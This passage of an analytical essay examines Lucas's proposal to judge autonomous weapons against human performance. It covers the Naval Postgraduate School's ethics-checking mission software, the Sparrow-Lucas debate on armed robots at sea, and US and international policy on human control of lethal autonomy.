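The group's earlier paper, *An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking* (Brutzman, McGhee and Davis, 2012), shows both the value of this testing and how it can fail. When the researchers rehearsed a simpler version of the mission, they noticed that the orders oddly sent the vehicle home after it failed to get a sample in Area A, even though it could try Area B. The software was following its instructions correctly, and only a higher authority could say whether the instructions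 were a mistake.

They then added questions about whether each task was ethically permissible, and reported 19 possible sequences. Under one rule, if the vehicle cannot ethically search Area A, it goes to task 4, the meeting. The printed program does the same. But in the printed log of the first test, the vehicle goes to Area B, which is task 3, and the total of 19 is correct only if it takes that route. All three authors had examined the 19 sequences and agreed that the program applied the constraints correctly. The 2013 paper reprints the rule and the log together. The mismatch does no harm in a simulated survey, but it is the sort that exhaustive testing is meant to catch, and people still have to notice it.

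### Constraints and the marine preserve

In the 2013 version, an ethical constraint is a yes-or-no question attached to a task, such as whether the vehicle is outside a hazardous area. The answer must be acceptable before the task starts and stay acceptable while it runs. A violation counts as failure of the task, so the plan follows the failure route that the testers have already checked, and the constraints add no new sequences.

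The paper includes an early version of Lucas's case of the submarine that escapes into a marine preserve. Brutzman and colleagues called the pursuing vehicle's operation "semi-autonomous". The operation satisfies Precept 6 because the vehicle never decides by itself to continue the chase.

The case also shows a weakness of having only two outcomes. A vehicle that loses track of the submarine should probably search again, while one that reaches the preserve should ask for instructions. If both events count as "failure", both lead to the same next task. The paper suggested a third outcome for ethical violations, which would let planners send the vehicle somewhere different and let investigators see afterward which constraint had stopped it.

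### How the design differs from Arkin's governor

| | Arkin's ethical governor | Naval Postgraduate School software |
|---|---|---|
| When it checks the rules | Each time the robot proposes a lethal action | Before and during every task, lethal or not |
| Who or what answers the questions | The robot's perception system | A supervising person, a simulation or the vehicle's sensors |
| What people test beforehand | Selected scenarios in simulation | Every route through the mission plan |
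| What happens after a violation | It blocks the strike or looks for another way to carry it out | The task fails and the plan moves to its next step |

The Navy school's design is easier to trust because it does less. Arkin's governor must handle any combination of targets, buildings and weapons it meets, and nobody could list all of those in advance. It also estimates civilian harm, but the 2013 paper gives no procedure for this. The Navy school's exhaustive tests cover only what the vehicle does with an answer, not whether the answer is true. A vehicle that mistakes a trawler for an enemy submarine can still follow an approved sequence of orders. Once sensors replace the person at the keyboard, both designs depend on correct perception.

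Brutzman and colleagues exaggerated the contrast between their approach and Arkin's. They described his aim as a robot that could itself be "held meaningfully responsible" for its errors, but Arkin had written that a human must always bear responsibility. They were fairer about their chosen environment, the sea, which they called "relatively free of potential moral hazards" compared with land or air. Charts show most structures on the seabed, and trawlers and divers are easy to locate. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* also describes distinguishing friends, enemies and neutrals as much simpler on the ocean than on land.

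The requirement that every question have a determinable answer is a harder limit. Unlike "Is the vehicle inside the preserve?", the question "Would the harm to civilians be excessive?" often has no such answer, and making it yes-or-no only moves the judgment to whoever supplies the answer. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, argued that following the laws of war demands far more of a machine than people may realize, partly because the meaning of rules varies. Brutzman and colleagues conceded in their 2012 paper that coded ethical judgments could not yet be expected to match human ones, so on those judgments the vehicle would have failed the Arkin test. Neither paper measured human crews on the same mission, so the software had no human baseline to meet.

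### The project after Lucas

The group had run earlier versions of its control software on real underwater vehicles, but it tested the ethical constraints in simulation. In an April 2016 statement included in the slides for *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robotic Vehicles*, McGhee called it "a moral imperative" to immediately put some constraints into every robot capable of harm, without waiting for better artificial intelligence. Lucas did not co-author *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2018).

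The project adopted the third outcome. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) worked with researchers from the defense company Raytheon on *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, which gives every task separate routes for success, failure and an ethical constraint. It also translates missions into a formal language in which software can prove that no route through the plan breaks a constraint. The proof assumes that the vehicle can recognize when it is about to break a constraint and that the people who wrote the plan have already settled any conflict between ethical priorities, though a soldier in a village finds both tasks difficult.

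The example missions also became more realistic. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* lists a search for a sailor overboard, the tracking of a lifeboat, the defense of a merchant ship against pirates, and a decoy involving a hospital ship. A tool demonstrated at the school in December 2020 runs through every variation of a mission and detects loops. In 2021 the team worked on recording data from unmanned vehicles so that others could replay and test it.

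In *Meaningful Metrics for Demonstrating Ethical Supervision of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman and Blais (2021) warned that people too easily draw general conclusions from the measurements they know how to take. Commanders would make the same mistake with a benchmark under Precept 10 if they sent a robot to accept surrenders after testers had measured it only on patrols. Lavoisier's *Trolley Crash*, a 2024 book on measuring ethical AI, lists a chapter by Brutzman and Blais on such metrics and another by the project's members on compliance with doctrine and ethics.

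## Objections to the human baseline, 2010–2026

Under Lucas's rules, the case for fielding a robot depends on how well people do the same job. Some critics doubt that a robot could match soldiers at the tasks that matter most. Others would not let a robot choose whom to kill even if it made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

Lucas worked through many of these objections with an opponent, the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (Sparrow and Lucas 2016) considers armed robots on and under the sea. They disagreed about whether autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves, and they deliberately left that question open.

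### Doubts that a robot could pass

In a 2010 journal issue that Lucas introduced, Noel Sharkey doubted that machines could tell civilians from combatants. This is hardest in counterinsurgency, where identifying a combatant takes complex judgments about context. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) gave the example of a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos argued that more data will not solve this problem, because AI computes but does not judge.

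Ramos's own experience, however, suggests that the human baseline can be low. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers with powerful scopes and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm where the enemy was. Ramos authorized them to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepted that the outcome might have been different with software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions. Arkin expected better of robots partly because they could process information in this way. But Ramos wanted the software only to inform a human's decision.

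If Sharkey and Ramos are right about machines, a robot will fail the Arkin test in a village, and under Lucas's rules it will not be deployed there. So their objection is a reason to expect failure, but it does not show that the standard is wrong. It is also a reason to distrust a pass, because an enemy who learns what the robot looks for can imitate civilians in those respects, and trials held before deployment may not test for that.

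The computer scientist William Fleischman called Arkin's ethical governor an "ethical smoke-screen". The charge is fair if anyone offers the governor as proof that a robot will act lawfully, because the governor does not check whether targets have been identified correctly. The charge is weaker against the Arkin test, which counts all the robot's violations, including those that result from misidentifying a target.

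Sparrow and Lucas expected that if robots ever managed distinction anywhere, they would manage it at sea. The open ocean has fewer potential targets, sonar and radar separate military from civilian vessels fairly well, and civilian submarines are rare. Even there, they found four hard cases:

- A neutral country's warship may be the same type as the enemy's, so the robot has to infer its nationality from its past movements and present behavior. Attacking only ships that are already firing would avoid the problem but make the robot much less useful.
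- An enemy ship may surrender with lights, flags or a change of posture. Warships might one day carry an electronic surrender beacon, but until then the robot must read the existing signals.
- A ship may be too badly damaged either to fight or to signal surrender.
- A merchant ship may be carrying enemy troops, and a robot is unlikely to be able to board and search it.

These cases qualify the claim in the 2013 software paper, which Lucas also co-wrote, that the sea is relatively free of moral hazards.

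The surrender case also shows that testers must first decide what they are testing. Firing on a ship that has clearly surrendered is a war crime, but if the ship surrenders after a submarine has launched a torpedo at it, its destruction is a tragedy and not a crime. An armed robot submersible could count as a very advanced torpedo or as a small submarine. If testers treat it as a torpedo, the human baseline is an officer who can do nothing after firing, whereas if they treat it as a submarine, the baseline is a crew that keeps watching for signs of surrender. The torpedo comparison becomes less convincing the longer the robot operates alone, and Sparrow and Lucas doubted that it would hold for a delay of days.

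### The split over proportionality

Sparrow and Lucas disagreed openly about proportionality. Sparrow had argued that weighing deaths against military advantage requires a detailed understanding of how the world works, which machines would lack for the foreseeable future. Lucas was less pessimistic. He thought people were not very good at these judgments either, and that the potential to outperform people was an important part of the promise of autonomous weapons.

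Some features of naval war support Lucas. Few civilians are present, so fewer attacks require weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Naval battles also involve fewer units with fewer options, so a computer could more plausibly estimate the military advantage of sinking one ship.

Other features support Sparrow. Wind, tides and complex ecosystems make environmental damage hard to predict, and people disagree about the value of a coral reef. Sparrow and Lucas also held that the lives of enemy combatants matter ethically, although the legal rule usually counts only civilian harm. In their view, it would be unethical to attack a base full of enemy troops who pose no immediate threat if the attacker knows that the enemy has agreed to surrender the next day, even if the attack harmed no civilians.

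Sparrow and Lucas jointly concluded that such judgments are "fiendishly difficult" even at sea and need knowledge and reasoning that computers lacked. That was closer to Sparrow's view than to Lucas's. Ten years of progress in AI have since weakened the argument that computers lack the necessary knowledge.

It is also hard to measure whether a robot judges proportionality better than people do. If a robot shoots a farmer, testers can establish that the farmer was a civilian and count the mistake, but if it bombs a house to kill one rifleman, experts may disagree about whether the harm was excessive. Testers could put the case to a panel of military lawyers, but that would measure only how often the robot agrees with the panel. To show that the robot's judgment is better, Lucas would need an independent way of recognizing better judgment, and he does not offer one in the article.

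### Whether fewer mistakes are enough

In the article, Sparrow and Lucas also raised an objection to the standard itself. People often behave badly, but for the duty not to take life unnecessarily, "morality demands perfection". If so, it is troubling to justify a weapon solely because it makes no more mistakes than the alternative. They did not settle the question, and wrote that they might well disagree about it.

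In 2023 the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller defended comparing machines with real humans rather than ideal ones. That is the better approach for a commander who has to choose between soldiers and robots. If soldiers at a checkpoint would wrongly shoot twice as many drivers as a robot would, the demand for perfection is at most a reason to close the checkpoint. It is not a reason to send the soldiers, because they fall further short of perfection than the robot does.

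The objection is stronger when the human baseline is used as a target for engineers. A soldier who wrongly kills someone has failed, however often other soldiers do the same, whereas an engineer whose robot matches the soldiers' average has met the benchmark in the contract, even if a cheap improvement to the sensors would save more lives. Lucas's Precept 4 partly corrects this by requiring forces to use the available means that promise the closest compliance with the law. But it covers only the choice among existing weapons, not better ones that someone could have built.

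### What a vessel without a crew owes

Sparrow and Lucas then argued that the human baseline may be too low for some robots. The San Remo Manual, a guide to the law of naval warfare, requires attackers to take "all feasible measures" to find out whether the area contains anything that is not a military objective. What is feasible depends partly on the danger to the people taking the measures. A submarine captain need not surface next to a possible enemy to get a better look, because the crew might die. A robot submersible has no crew, so the same rule might require it to launch sensor buoys, use active sonar, surface, or wait for a human supervisor's approval. On the strongest version of this argument, fully autonomous attacks would be unethical.

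Suppose, with invented numbers, that submarine crews identify ships from a safe depth and wrongly attack 3 of every 1,000. A robot working from the same depth also wrongly attacks 3, so it passes the Arkin test if the test only counts mistakes. But the robot could have surfaced first without putting a crew at risk, and with that precaution it would have wrongly attacked only 1.

Sparrow and Lucas replied that a precaution may not be feasible if it would probably get the vessel destroyed in battle, whether or not anyone is aboard. They added that other people may be relying on the vessel's mission, so its loss could lead to deaths elsewhere. Both replies are stronger against requiring a vessel to surface beside a warship than against requiring it to launch a buoy on a quiet patrol. They also weaken Arkin's case. He expected robots to be safer for civilians partly because a commander can sacrifice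 them, and that benefit disappears if navies protect robots as carefully as crews.

Lucas could answer the objection by counting a skipped precaution as a violation. Testers would then need a list of the precautions expected of an uncrewed vessel, which they could not get by observing human crews.

The most awkward of the proposed precautions is to have the robot consult a human supervisor whenever the risk of hitting the wrong target passes a set threshold. Estimating that risk may be no easier than identifying the target, and a submersible that transmits a question may reveal its position. Sparrow and Lucas doubted that militaries would find supervision attractive in the long term. They did not withdraw Lucas's Precept 6, which forbids leaving an attack solely to a machine, but their article shows how much that rule could disadvantage a navy underwater.

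The duty to rescue people lost at sea raises a similar problem. Ships must help when they can do so without serious danger to themselves, and leaving survivors behind is harder to justify when a robotic vessel has no crew at risk. But a vessel that cannot rescue anyone may have no such duty, just as nobody expects a cruise missile to pick up survivors. A navy could therefore avoid the obligation by leaving out rescue equipment. Sparrow and Lucas suggested that larger armed vessels might carry inflatable life rafts or emergency beacons, and noted that some people might consider it unethical to deploy such vessels without any means of helping.

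### Objections that no trial could answer

Sparrow also argued elsewhere that delegating killing to a machine fails to respect the person it kills. The 2016 article describes the wider disagreement behind this. If the laws of war exist mainly to protect noncombatants, a robot that protects them as well as people do should be acceptable, and using one that does better may be a duty, as Lucas believed. If the laws are instead demands on the human being who decides to kill, a robot cannot comply with them, however many trials it passes, because nobody makes that decision at the moment of the attack.

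Navies have long used weapons of this kind, which is one difficulty for this objection. The American CAPTOR system, in service since 1979, sits moored underwater, listens for enemy submarines and fires a torpedo without direct human input. It caused no significant international outcry. But Sparrow and Lucas urged caution because CAPTOR stays in one place, crews on the surface may feel they have little to fear from it, and it had not yet killed a noncombatant. The fact that states have tolerated CAPTOR also does not show that using such weapons is right.

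A reliable robot might also do harm without firing. If merchant crews refuse to sail through waters that armed robots patrol, they lose some of their freedom of navigation, even if an accidental attack is extremely unlikely. Similarly, the law already bans drifting mines that do not disarm themselves within an hour, although any one ship is unlikely to hit one.

Lucas opposed a ban as premature, ill informed and unenforceable. According to the joint article, states once argued about whether to allow submarines but ended up allowing them, and will probably do the same with armed robots at sea.

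These are better arguments against a treaty than against Wallach's proposal to class the weapons as evil in themselves. A ban based on the worry that robots will make too many mistakes is premature, because trials might show otherwise, but there is no reason to wait for trials if letting a machine decide to kill is itself wrong. A law that many states would break might be useless, but that does not make the conduct acceptable. Lucas's direct reply to Wallach concerned accountability, so it did not answer Sparrow's point about respect. Lucas returned to engineers' duties in his 2023 book, but fulfilling those duties can only make a weapon safer, not settle whether a machine may choose its victims.

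### US policy and the language of human control

US policy in 2013 allowed a robot to be both autonomous and lethal under certain conditions, although an account of Lucas's talk at Santa Clara that year reported that it could be only one or the other. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), let crewed ships and bases defend themselves against sudden or massed attacks with supervised autonomous weapons, as long as the weapons did not select people as targets. Other lethal autonomous weapons needed approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding.

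The Pentagon kept this basic approach when it revised the directive in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who headed the responsible policy office, said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the risks.

The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains both a human-control requirement and a performance standard, but they differ from Lucas's. The control requirement is that designers leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person must approve each attack. Officials could approve Anderson and Waxman's robot that shoots snipers on its own under the directive, although it would violate Precept 6.

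The directive requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. Designers must also reduce unintended engagements, including those that cause unlawful levels of civilian harm, to "acceptable levels". Because the directive does not compare the weapon with people, officials could accept a robot that makes more mistakes than soldiers do or reject one that makes fewer.

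The directive may be changing. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* noted that this was the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The memorandum calls for faster AI adoption and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but does not mention a human baseline. Wood and Hamilton's *Winning by the Rules* (2026) still described the 2023 directive's senior review as a current requirement on 23 September, about three weeks after the deadline.

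Wood and Hamilton also identified a practical problem for any performance standard. Militaries have good reason to keep retraining AI weapons on fresh battlefield data, but even a small change in the data can alter a system's behavior in ways that are hard to trace. Testing one version can take longer than building the next. A pass on the Arkin test would apply only to the version tested, so each retrained version might need hundreds of new trials.

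Congress has considered writing the policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), in June the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft that would keep the phrase about human judgment and make the review process a legal requirement. Weapons would need to allow supervision, intervention and manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could provide the data on robots for Lucas's comparison, though testers would still need similar records for soldiers.

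NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* pointed out that the draft does not explain what human judgment would involve. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who was behind some of the draft's provisions, said that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm", the opposite of what Lucas had argued at Santa Clara.

International discussions have also centered on human control. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the group of government experts that discusses these weapons, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Britain's policy refers to "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". States have not agreed on a definition of the weapons for use in international forums (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so governments that endorse the same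 phrase may permit different machines. None of these phrases sets an error rate, so a robot with an attentive supervisor could satisfy all of them and still kill more civilians than soldiers would in its place.
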